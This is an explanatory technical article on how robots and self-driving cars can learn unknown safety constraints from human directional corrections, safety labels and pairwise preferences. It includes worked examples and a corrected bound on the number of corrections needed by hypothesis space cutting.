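# Learning unknown safety constraints from human corrections and pairwise preferences in robots and driving

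## Why safety constraints have to be learned, and what people can be asked

A safety constraint is a limit that a machine must respect no matter how much breaking it would help with the task. Robots and self-driving cars usually have a clear task, such as reaching an address or pouring a glass of water, but the people who build and use them often cannot write down the limit. In constraint learning, a person instead nudges the machine to one side, labels a stretch of its behaviour as safe or unsafe, or picks the safer of two runs, and an algorithm infers a limit that fits this feedback. The methods come from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward.

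The gap between a car and the one ahead of it is a typical case. The United Nations' 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to keep "at a sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. In the United States, the Iowa Code's *Following too closely* (2025) forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", with regard to speed, traffic and the condition of the highway. Neither rule gives a figure, so human drivers use their judgement. Software needs a function that computes whether the gap is acceptable from the speed, the road and the traffic.

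Writing that function by hand is hard. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that travel time is easy to define as a car's goal, but a full definition of unsafe driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and much else, and account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. Even a correct function might take too much computation to evaluate in a detailed simulator. People also disagree about what feels safe. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, give the example of a robot waiter that some diners are comfortable having a foot or two away, while others would like it to stay further off.

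Unlike a written limit, an inferred one may differ from the limit the person had in mind and produce acceptable behaviour only in the situations that someone tested.

### Limits and penalties

A safety constraint rules out an action however much reward it would bring, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose a car earns one point for every second it saves and loses ten for cutting in too close ahead of a lorry. It will then cut in whenever that saves more than ten seconds. Raising the penalty to fifty only raises the threshold to fifty seconds. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) make this point about collisions, which a car must avoid outright.

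Penalties are also hard to set. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety she wants. A penalty that is too small lets the system learn unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may keep it from learning anything.

Sometimes no fixed penalty can replace a constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where the sine equals the limit and the cosine is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c\,\sin x$ for a fixed coefficient $c$. This function curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint and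 no $c$ yields $\pi/6$. For any $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1 it is at 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the solution sacrifices performance for more safety than the limit requires.

In convex problems a suitable penalty coefficient exists, but someone still has to find it, and driving and robot control are seldom convex. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a constraint that holds on training data may fail on new data.

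A more basic objection to constraints is that someone still has to write the cost function, which scores how unsafe each state and action is. A mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions too. They also conjecture that learned prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than learned goals, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. This answer is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on how well the cost function is learned.

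### Limiting every plan

Research on learned constraints uses two formal settings. One is model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action of the plan and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. Write $\xi$ for a planned trajectory, the sequence of states and actions over the next $T$ steps. At each moment the controller in Xie and colleagues' version solves

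$$\min_{\xi} \; J(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_\theta(\xi) \le 0,$$

where every step of $\xi$ must also obey the known physics of the robot. $J$ is the task objective, for instance distance from the goal plus effort, and the designer knows it. The function $g_\theta$ is the safety constraint, and the plan is acceptable when its value is zero or less. The designer chooses the form of $g_\theta$ but does not know the parameters $\theta$.

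Xie and colleagues mostly use a weighted sum of features,

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi),$$

in which each feature $\phi_i$ measures something about the plan. They fix the weight of $\phi_0$ at 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the limit where it was.

For a car that follows another at a steady speed $v$, with a smallest gap of $s$ metres, a one-parameter version could be $g_\theta = \theta v - s$. The car then has to stay at least $\theta$ seconds behind. At 20 metres per second, $\theta = 1$ requires a gap of 20 metres and $\theta = 2$ requires 40. Defining "sufficient" now means finding only one number, which is convenient, but it assumes that the person's idea of a safe gap is proportional to speed. If it is not, no value of $\theta$ is right. This is called misspecification, which means that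 no constraint the learner can represent matches what the person means.

### Limiting the average

The other setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Here the system learns a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action $a$ in each state $s$, over many episodes. The environment returns a reward $r(s,a)$ and, separately, a cost $c(s,a)$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

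where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes the policy produces and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later steps a little less weight. The threshold $d$ is the largest total cost, on average per episode, that still counts as acceptable. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows $d$ but not the cost function. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat both as unknown and fold the threshold into the learned cost, so that their limit is always zero.

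This is a weaker requirement than in MPC, where every plan has to satisfy the constraint. With a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, no discounting and a threshold of 25, a policy that alternates between episodes with 0 and 40 unsafe steps is within its limit, because it averages 20. Better task performance still can't justify an average above the threshold, but a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants that limit the probability of a high-cost episode, the average cost over the worst episodes, or the cost in each state separately.

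Most experiments in this second setting run in simulators with a built-in cost function, called the true cost. The learner does not see it, and the researchers use it afterwards for grading. Usually, a script also uses the true cost to answer the learner's questions in place of a person. This simulated labeller makes no errors from fatigue or from misreading the scene, and its judgments stay the same unless somebody programs them to change.

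### Training under a cost limit

When the cost function is available, a common way to train a policy is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small, cautious steps. The Lagrangian part turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the policy's average total reward and average total cost. PPO tries to increase

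$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

and at intervals the program updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Take $d = 25$ and $\eta = 0.01$. If the current policy averages a cost of 40, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. At an average of 15 it falls by 0.1, which leaves more room for the task. Nobody has to guess the right penalty, because training searches for it.

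Later experiments use PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost as the reference for methods that infer the cost from feedback. It is a useful reference, but other methods can outperform it. When Ray and colleagues ran it on 18 simulated tasks, it reduced the average constraint violation to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but it also reduced the reward to 24% of plain PPO's. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that updating $\lambda$ automatically does not guarantee meeting the limit. They compared two update rules and found that the better one depended on the task and the chosen threshold. A method that beats the reference on some task has therefore not necessarily found a better constraint, because the reference may have been badly tuned for that task.

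### Corrections, labels and comparisons

A directional correction specifies which way the robot should change its motion, such as left, but not by how much. In Xie and colleagues' scheme, a person watches the robot move and can intervene at any moment through its controls, for example by turning a steering wheel, touching a pedal or pushing an arm. Each correction lets the robot discard the parameter values that contradict it, a procedure the team calls hypothesis space cutting.

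Ignoring the size of the correction makes the person's job easier because she cannot overshoot, and on average half of all possible directions count as right. But she still has to be present while the robot runs, see trouble coming, and act while the robot is inside the region she considers safe, because a correction made after a car has crashed, for example, does not show where the limit was.

Evaluators can give safety labels without time pressure. Chirra and colleagues show the evaluator a whole trajectory between training rounds, then split it into segments and ask whether each one is safe. A segment counts as unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. They chose this rule because people tend to be inconsistent when they count unsafe moments or judge by general impression. Shorter segments locate the unsafe behavior more precisely but require more answers from the evaluator. Each label is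 an absolute judgement, so the evaluator must already have a boundary between safe and unsafe in mind and apply it consistently.

To give a pairwise preference, a person only has to say which of two trajectories is better or safer, without needing to know where the safety boundary lies. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered preference queries with a separate group of 12 who corrected a robot by moving it with their hands. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the corrections, and there was no evidence that the queries took more mental effort. The queries concerned the robot's reward rather than a safety limit, but the physical effort of choosing between two options should be much the same. However, Xie and colleagues point out that early in training both trajectories may be equally poor, which leaves the person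 little basis for choosing.

### From a preference to a probability

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people make them. Nearly all the work on preferences uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option is a logistic function of the difference between the two options' scores. For safety the score is the total cost $C(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, and lower is better. Li and colleagues write the chance that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

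$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}}.$$

If $\tau_1$ has cost 2 and $\tau_2$ has cost 3, then under the model the person picks $\tau_1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and picks the more dangerous $\tau_2$ in roughly one comparison out of four. The probability of picking $\tau_1$ is 0.5 when the costs are equal and about 0.95 when the cost of $\tau_2$ is higher by 3. The learning algorithm looks for the cost function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

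The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs. Costs of 102 and 103 give the same probability, 0.73, as costs of 2 and 3, so a learner could rank every trajectory correctly without identifying which ones are acceptable. The threshold has to come from other information. PbCRL, the method of Li and colleagues, uses safety labels, which it treats as comparisons with an imaginary trajectory exactly on the limit.

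### Why demonstrations are often not enough

A machine can learn safety constraints by watching an expert do the task safely and copying the limits she respects. This can work well when good demonstrations are easy to obtain, but often they aren't. An expert may need a lot of time to produce them, a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer through a whole task, and a human body moves differently from the robot learning from it.

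Safe behaviour carries little information about where safety ends. If a driver always stays 50 metres back, we learn that 50 metres is acceptable, but not whether 30 is. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that an expert's demonstrations can't be used to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. Algorithms that try to choose anyway tend to forbid everything the expert did not do.

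Chou and colleagues recover some of the missing information by inference. If the expert did the task as well as safety allowed, then any trajectory that would have done it better must have been unsafe. This yields examples of unsafe behaviour without anyone having to demonstrate it. The inference requires the designer to know exactly what the expert was optimising, and the expert to have been close to optimal.

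Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint, which helps because different goals bring the expert up against different parts of the boundary. Their condition for identifying the constraint exactly calls for as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with the constraint limiting each policy. A toy world of 100 states and 4 actions would need 400 policies.

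People also may not want what they demonstrate. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 people drive in a simulator and later ride through the same situations as passengers. The cars drove in several styles, including the participant's own, though participants weren't told this. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and believed that the style they preferred was theirs. All the participants were students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) also found that only some people liked a car that mirrored their driving, while the majority preferred a passive one. If a car inferred its following distance from a driver who prefers a more defensive style than her own, it would learn to follow more closely than she wants as a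 passenger.

### What it means to have learned a constraint

Researchers use "learned" for results of quite different strength. In the strictest sense, it means that the algorithm has recovered the right parameters. Xie and colleagues define these as a small region of values rather than a single point, because a person's idea of safety shifts a little from moment to moment, and learning succeeds when $\theta$ lands inside that region. Researchers can check this directly only if they know the region, which in practice means that they wrote the constraint themselves and had a simulated labeller answer according to it.

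Most reinforcement learning papers test whether the trained policy keeps the true cost under the threshold. This is a weaker standard than recovering the exact constraint, because a policy can meet it with a wrong one. If a person would accept a gap of one second and the car has learned two, the car keeps the true cost low even though the constraint it learned is wrong. Kim and colleagues defend the weaker standard. They regard exact recovery as a distraction in realistic problems, and prove instead that their policy can approach the expert's level of safety while doing the task at least as well. That may be enough for one fixed task. It is less reassuring if the learned constraint is used for a new task, where the reward may lead the policy into states that the old policy never reached.

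Studies with real people usually have no true cost function to check against, so researchers ask participants whether they are satisfied with what they saw. This is useful, and for something like a comfortable distance from a diner's chair, satisfaction may be the only standard. But it covers only the situations the person watched. Suppose a participant wants a two-second gap and the car has learned to stay a fixed 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the two rules give the same distance, so she will have no complaint. At 30 metres per second, her rule requires 60 metres, but the car will still follow at 40.

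## How directional corrections narrow down a constraint

Suppose a robot has to stop short of a person and doesn't know only how close she will let it come. It tries the middle of the possible range. If she waves it back, her limit lies in the half further from her, and the robot can discard the nearer half. Each such answer yields exactly one bit of information, as Boyd notes in lecture slides on cutting-plane methods. Ten answers narrow an eight-metre range to less than a centimetre.

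Xie and colleagues' hypothesis space cutting method does the same for constraints with many parameters. The hypothesis space is the set of parameter values that the corrections so far have not ruled out. The method never restores discarded values, so misinterpreting a push can eliminate the correct ones.

### Correcting an objective

The method grew out of earlier work on objectives. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, had a robot learn what a person wanted it to minimise. The objective was a weighted sum of known features plus a fixed penalty for ending up away from the goal, and only the weights were unknown. The robot planned the best trajectory $\xi_k$ under its current guess and carried it out while the person pushed it one way or another. The team assumed that each push $a_k$ satisfies

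$$\langle -\nabla J(\xi_k, \theta^*),\; a_k \rangle > 0,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the weights the person has in mind. The vector $-\nabla J$ is the change in the controls that would lower her objective fastest, and the inner product is positive whenever the push points within 90 degrees of it. The objective is linear in the weights, so this inequality is linear too. It rules out every set of weights on one side of a flat boundary.

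Earlier methods also used the size of a correction. They assumed that the corrected motion would be better than the original, and this assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the robot improves. Suppose a drone should fly at 10 metres, and being too high is as bad as being too low. From 7 metres, any upward correction of less than 6 metres is an improvement. From 9.5 metres, the correction has to be smaller than 1 metre. In both cases, a directional correction only has to point upward.

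Jin and colleagues compared the magnitude and directional methods on a simulated pendulum, using a script to supply corrections of three sizes. With the largest corrections, 0.00125, the magnitude method became unstable after about 30 updates, and the pendulum's motion suddenly got worse after nearly matching the desired motion. Corrections of 0.0008 avoided this but made learning slow. At 0.001, the pendulum ended up moving as desired, but the learned weights were wrong. The directional method found the true weights at all three sizes.

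Directional corrections also worked better than magnitude corrections with people. Seventeen volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to reach round an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. They played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which one they were using. For the arm, 98% of rounds succeeded with directional corrections and 80% with magnitude corrections, and a successful round took an average of 3.7 corrections instead of 11.2. For the quadrotor, the success rates were 94% and 82%, with 3.3 and 12.2 corrections. Part of the gap may come from the keyboard, because participants set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key.

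In both games, the volunteers taught the robot to avoid an obstacle by changing its objective. The robot learned weights whose best trajectory happened to miss the obstacle, but those weights did not make the obstacle off limits. With a new goal, the same weights could produce a trajectory that hits it.

### What the algorithm assumes about a push

Xie and colleagues put the unknown weights into the constraint instead. The task objective $J$ is now known, and the robot has to learn the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ of the features in $g_\theta(\xi) \le 0$. For planning they replace this hard limit with a barrier, a term that rises steeply near the limit. The robot minimises

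$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big).$$

The quantity $-g_\theta$ is the safety margin. When this margin is large, the logarithm changes slowly. As it approaches zero, the barrier term grows without bound, so no gain on the task can make up for reaching the limit, as a large enough gain could under an ordinary penalty. The designer chooses the positive number $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the discount factor of the same name. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the robot further inside the limit. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the plan approaches the solution of the original constrained problem.

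For example, suppose a robot slides a tray along a table towards a diner. Its plan is a single number $u$, the position where the tray will stop. The best position for the task is 10, so $J = (u-10)^2$. The diner does not want the tray to go beyond $\theta$, so $g_\theta = u - \theta$. Let $\gamma = 4$.

The algorithm relies on three assumptions about the person's corrections. One is that they lower $B$ on average. If $\theta_H$ is the constraint parameter she has in mind and $\bar a$ is her average correction to the plan $\xi_i$, then

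$$\langle \bar a,\; -\nabla B(\xi_i,\theta_H)\rangle \ge 0.$$

Another condition is that the person corrects the robot while its plan is still safe by her own standard ($g_{\theta_H}(\xi_i) < 0$). This applies to the whole plan, which runs some way into the future, not just to the robot's current position. In the team's drone game, participants could see the planned path on the screen, but someone who sees only the robot has to guess where it is about to go.

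The remaining assumption is that she cares more about safety, relative to the task, as the margin shrinks. This follows from the form of the barrier, whose gradient gives

$$-\nabla B = -\nabla J \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{-g_{\theta_H}}\,\nabla g_{\theta_H}.$$

Suppose the diner's limit is 8. If the robot plans to stop the tray at 6, the task pulls it forward with strength $2(10-6) = 8$ and the barrier pushes it back with strength $4/2 = 2$, so she should wave it forward. At 7.5, the pull is 5 and the push is 8, so she should wave it back even though the tray is still within her limit. The pull and push are equal at about 7.27.

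### Two inequalities from each correction

When a correction $a$ arrives, the robot keeps only the values of $\theta$ under which the correction would make sense. Such a value has to satisfy

$$\langle a, \nabla J(\xi_i)\rangle + \frac{\gamma}{-g_\theta(\xi_i)}\,\langle a, \nabla g_\theta(\xi_i)\rangle \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad g_\theta(\xi_i) < 0.$$

The left-hand condition has $\theta$ in the denominator, which would make it awkward to use. But the right-hand condition guarantees that $-g_\theta$ is positive, so multiplying by it leaves the direction of the inequality unchanged:

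$$-g_\theta(\xi_i)\,\langle a, \nabla J(\xi_i)\rangle + \gamma\,\langle a, \nabla g_\theta(\xi_i)\rangle \le 0.$$

Now $\theta$ appears only through $g_\theta$ and its gradient, and both are linear in the weights. Writing $\phi$ for the list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_r$ and collecting terms gives the direction inequality

$$\theta^{\mathsf T} h_i \le b_i, \qquad h_i = -\langle a,\nabla J\rangle\,\phi + \gamma\,\langle a,\nabla\phi\rangle, \qquad b_i = \langle a,\nabla J\rangle\,\phi_0 - \gamma\,\langle a,\nabla\phi_0\rangle,$$

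where the robot can compute every quantity in $h_i$ and $b_i$ from its own plan and the push. The other condition becomes the safety inequality

$$\theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(\xi_i) < -\phi_0(\xi_i).$$

The robot intersects its hypothesis space with both. If the person pushes ten times as hard, $h_i$ and $b_i$ become ten times as large and the cut stays where it was, so the size of a correction doesn't matter.

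The boundary of the direction inequality always passes through the robot's current guess $\theta_i$. The plan $\xi_i$ minimises $B$ under that guess, so the gradient of $B$ at $\xi_i$ is zero and the inequality holds with equality for any correction. The robot therefore fixes one point on the boundary when it chooses its guess, and the person's correction determines how the boundary tilts around that point.

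The features can be complicated, even the outputs of a neural network, as long as the robot learns only the weight on each feature. If it also learned parameters inside the features, the cuts would generally no longer be flat, and the convergence argument would not apply.

### A correction in time and a correction too late

Suppose the robot with the tray knows that $\theta$ lies between 4 and 12. It tries the middle value, 8, and plans to stop where the derivative of $B$ is zero:

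$$2(u-10) + \frac{4}{8-u} = 0, \qquad u = 9-\sqrt{3} \approx 7.27.$$

The diner waves the tray back, so $a = -1$. The safety inequality requires $\theta$ to be greater than 7.27. The direction inequality becomes $4/(\theta - 7.27) \ge 5.46$, so $\theta$ is at most 8. This one correction shrinks the range of $\theta$ from 8 units to 0.73.

This works well if her limit is 7.5. The robot next guesses 7.63 and plans to stop at 6.97. She would like it to stop at 6.86, where task and safety balance for her, so she waves it back again. Its third guess is 7.45, so it plans to stop at 6.82, and this time she waves it forward. The range is now 7.45 to 7.63, which contains her limit, and further corrections keep halving it.

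If her limit is 6, the first plan has already crossed it. She waves the tray back in the same way, and the robot again discards every value below 7.27, including the correct one. Further waves only bring the guess closer to 7.27. With that value the robot plans to stop at 6.67, so it will still cross her limit however often she corrects it. The direction inequality alone would have kept every value from 4 to 8. The safety inequality removes 6 because it rests on the assumption that she acted in time.

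Fixing $\gamma$ can also make the robot rule out the person's true limit. A diner with a limit of 7.9 might be comfortable with less margin and give corrections that correspond to $\gamma = 1$. She wants the tray to stop at 7.68, so she waves it forward from 7.27. The robot, which assumes $\gamma = 4$, infers that her limit is at least 8 and discards 7.9. Xie and colleagues varied $\gamma$ between 0.01 and 10 in simulation and found that the number of corrections hardly changed. However, their script computed its corrections from the same function $B$ that the robot was minimising, so they did not test what happens when the person and the robot make different trade-offs.

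### Choosing the next guess

With one parameter, the obvious next guess is the middle of the interval. With two or more, the hypothesis space is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which has several kinds of centre. The next cut passes through the guess, so if the guess is near a corner, the cut might remove only a sliver. The robot can't control which way the person will push, so it should choose a guess where any cut will remove a substantial piece.

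The centroid, or centre of mass, has the best-known guarantee. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, recalls Grünbaum's theorem that a cut through the centroid leaves at most $1-(r/(r+1))^r$ of the volume in $r$ dimensions, which is always below about 63%. But the centroid is hard to compute when there are many parameters. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the space is easy to find but has no comparable guarantee.

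Xie and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues before them, use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. An ellipsoid can stretch to follow a long, thin space where a ball could not. Describe the ellipsoid by its centre $d$ and a positive definite matrix $H$ that turns the unit ball into the right shape, and write each side of the hypothesis space as $\theta^{\mathsf T}n_j \le c_j$. The problem is then

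$$\max_{H,\,d}\; \log\det H \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert H n_j\rVert + d^{\mathsf T}n_j \le c_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

This is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the global optimum. The initial box has two sides per parameter, and each correction adds at most two more sides.

### How many corrections are enough

Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of corrections. They suppose that the person's acceptable values of $\theta$ include a ball of radius $\rho$, and that this ball lies inside the initial box $\Theta_0$. If every correction satisfies the assumptions, no cut touches the ball. But each cut through the centre shrinks the space, by a factor of at least $1-1/r$ according to the paper. The space cannot become smaller than the ball inside it, so the process has to end, with a guess in the acceptable region, within

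$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\,\rho^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)} \right\rceil$$

corrections, where $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

Nobody knows $\rho$ in practice, so the designer picks a small value, which then serves as the required precision. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the person will have any reason to make the corrections. The algorithm returns its current guess as soon as she is satisfied, and she has no reason to correct the robot near a part of the boundary it never approaches.

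The ball makes the assumption about corrections stricter than it first appears. According to the paper, half of all directions are acceptable for a single intended value, but the proof requires each correction to be right for every value in the ball at once. In two dimensions, a cut that has to keep one point can tilt by up to 90 degrees either way from the ideal. If it has to keep a whole disc and the guess is one radius away from the disc's edge, the permitted tilt is 60 degrees, and it falls to zero as the guess reaches the edge. Near the edge, a correction slightly off the ideal direction will remove some acceptable values. That does little harm if the person's idea of safety stays fixed, but the method is supposed to allow it to drift.

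### The shrink factor

The factor $1-1/r$ cannot be right for small $r$. With one parameter it equals zero, so a single correction would leave nothing, but cutting an interval in the middle leaves half. With two parameters it equals one half, which would hold whichever side the robot keeps only if every line through the centre divided the area in half.

A triangle is a counterexample. The centre of its largest inscribed ellipse is its centroid. A line through that point, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the height and so four-ninths of the area. If the robot keeps the other piece, five-ninths of the space is left.

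Both papers take the factor from *The method of inscribed ellipsoids* (Tarasov, Khachiyan and Èrlikh, 1988). Later work on that method measures progress by the volume of the inscribed ellipsoid rather than the volume of the space around it, and the guarantees are sound for that measure.

John's theorem, a classical result about inscribed ellipsoids, gives a guarantee for the space itself. Enlarging the largest inscribed ellipsoid $r$ times about its centre makes it cover the whole space, so the original ellipsoid has at least $1/r^r$ of the space's volume. Each correction cuts through the centre and removes half of the ellipsoid, which is at least $1/(2r^r)$ of the space. For two parameters, that is one-eighth. With 20 parameters, the space still shrinks exponentially, but the guaranteed share is only about 5 parts in $10^{27}$ per correction, which is too small to be useful in practice.

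Tracking the ellipsoid gives a far better result. Khachiyan showed in 1990 that after a cut through the centre, the largest ellipsoid in the remaining piece has at most 0.844 of the old one's volume, in any number of dimensions. He conjectured that the best possible constant was $\sqrt{e}/2$, about 0.824. Zhou, Zou and Liu (2026), in *A Spectral Proof of Khachiyan's Ellipsoid Conjecture*, proved it, with a proof that an AI language model found under human direction. Zhou then worked out the exact factor for each dimension:

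$$q_1 = \frac12, \qquad q_r = \frac12\left(\frac{r}{r-1}\right)^{(r-1)/2} \quad (r\ge 2).$$

| Parameters $r$ | Claimed share of the space left, $1-1/r$ | Largest share of the space left, from John's theorem | Largest share of the ellipsoid's volume left, $q_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.99984 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 0.95 | almost 1 | 0.814 |

This is enough to repair the bound on corrections. The ball of acceptable values stays inside the hypothesis space, so the largest inscribed ellipsoid can never have less volume than the ball. If the initial box extends a distance $L$ either side of its centre in every direction, the number of cuts $N$ that can leave the ball intact satisfies

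$$N \le \frac{r\,\ln(L/\rho)}{-\ln q_r}.$$

For five or more parameters, $q_r$ is smaller than $1-1/r$, so the published $K$ is still a valid limit. For two to four parameters, it is too low. The paper's pendulum example uses two parameters, a box with $L = 4$, and a target radius of 0.02. The published formula gives 16 corrections (the paper prints 17.28 because it omits the factor $\pi$ for the area of a circle), and the repaired bound is 31. Simulated runs needed about 12 on average, so the mistake had no visible effect in this example.

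To bound the volume of the space itself, *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) combines Khachiyan's result with John's theorem. The space is never more than $r^r$ times as large as its ellipsoid, and this factor applies only once, not at every cut, so the number of cuts needed is on the order of $r\log(r/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how small the space has to become. The factors 0.844, 0.824 and $q_r$ apply to cuts exactly through the centre. A solver finds the centre and the robot's plan only approximately, so a real cut may pass slightly to one side. The algorithm in *Bandit Convex Optimisation* guarantees only a cut close to the centre, so it needs a refinement of Khachiyan's result. Zhou and colleagues caution that their inequality does not account for numerical error.

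Even a correct bound can be much higher than the number of corrections people make. The constraint in the drone game has 20 weights, each initially between −80 and 100. To guarantee that the robot hits a target region of radius 10, the repaired formula allows up to 214 corrections, but participants usually had the drone flying through the gate after about 16. Worst-case bounds are often loose, but another, simpler explanation is that people stop correcting when the motion looks right, which can happen long before the robot has the right weights. In the pendulum simulation of Jin and colleagues, the motion settled after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20.

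### Detecting a limit outside the box

Xie and colleagues prove that if the initial box does not contain the person's limit, the hypothesis space shrinks onto the edge of the box. The cut from each correction retains the acceptable ball, which in this case lies outside the box. If a point well inside the box also remained after every cut, so would every line segment between that point and the ball, because flat cuts leave a convex region. These segments fill a cone, and the part of the cone inside the box has some volume. But the volume left inside the box goes to zero, so no such point can remain.

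The algorithm uses this as a test for misspecification. After $K-1$ corrections, it checks whether any weight is within a small distance of its upper or lower bound and, if so, reports that the hypothesis space is probably wrong. A correct limit very close to the edge of the box would also trigger this report, so the next step after a positive result is to rerun the algorithm with a larger box.

Missed cases are more worrying. In this example, the robot considers only limits from 4 to 12, and the test catches a diner who is more permissive than that but misses one who is stricter. If a diner would let the tray go as far as 14, she keeps waving it forward, the guesses go 8, 10, 11, 11.5 and so on towards 12, and the test works. If her limit is 3, the first plan, 7.27, is already far beyond it, so all her corrections come too late. The guesses settle near 7.27, more than three units from either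 end of the range, and the robot reports nothing.

The theorem also assumes that some set of weights, inside or outside the box, expresses what the person means. If the features are wrong, no such set exists. In the earlier example of a car that must stay $\theta$ seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the passenger might want a gap of 40 metres at 20 metres per second but only 45 metres at 30. These gaps correspond to $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = 1.5$, so no single value fits both. If the car learns on slow roads first, its hypothesis space shrinks towards 2, and later corrections on fast roads cannot expand it again. With an initial range of 0 to 4, the final guess is in the middle, so the failure goes undetected.

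Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the person is satisfied with the learned constraint. This is practical, but it makes the person's satisfaction the test of whether the features are adequate.

### Single pushes and emergency stops

The theory concerns the average correction, but the algorithm cuts the hypothesis space after each one. Jin and colleagues describe getting an average either from several corrections during one run or by having the robot repeat the same plan while the person corrects it each time. Xie and colleagues' procedure treats each push as if it were the average, which makes learning faster and lets the robot respond at once. However, someone who pushes the right way nine times out of ten is right on average but has less than a one in five chance of making 16 corrections without a wrong one.

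If the robot leaves the region the person considers safe, she can press an emergency stop and restart it from a safe position. The stop may prevent damage, but it doesn't rule out any of the possible constraints, so the robot is likely to make the same plan again after the restart.

The tray example shows how this can leave a person stuck. A diner with a limit of 8.5 correctly waves the tray forward from 7.27, which leaves 8 to 12 as the range of possible limits. The robot next guesses 10 and plans to stop at 8.59, just past her limit. If she waves it back, the safety inequality rules out 8.5. If she stops it, the robot guesses 10 again and makes the same plan.

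A robot that moves gradually gives people a better chance to correct it before its plan reaches the limit. When Jin and colleagues had a novice teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate, it came too close to the left pillar on the third run and stopped automatically. The user had already pushed it the other way, and that correction still counted. The fourth run succeeded. In their drone game, Xie and colleagues also chose the initial box so that the drone would at first refuse to approach the gate. But a cautious start does not rule out a later overshoot, because the next guess can be much less cautious than the last, as in the tray example.

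If people press the stop only when the current plan breaks their limit, a press implies that $g_{\theta_H}(\xi_i) \ge 0$, which the robot could use as one more linear inequality. For the diner with a limit of 8.5, this would narrow the range from 8–12 to 8–8.59, which still contains the right answer. The inequality would also always rule out the robot's current guess, because the robot's plan is safe under that guess.

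## What the correction experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested hypothesis space cutting first with corrections from a script, then with corrections from 15 people. The script used the true constraint to make its corrections and stopped once the learned weights were close enough to the true ones. The people did not see the weights and stopped when they were happy with how the robot moved.

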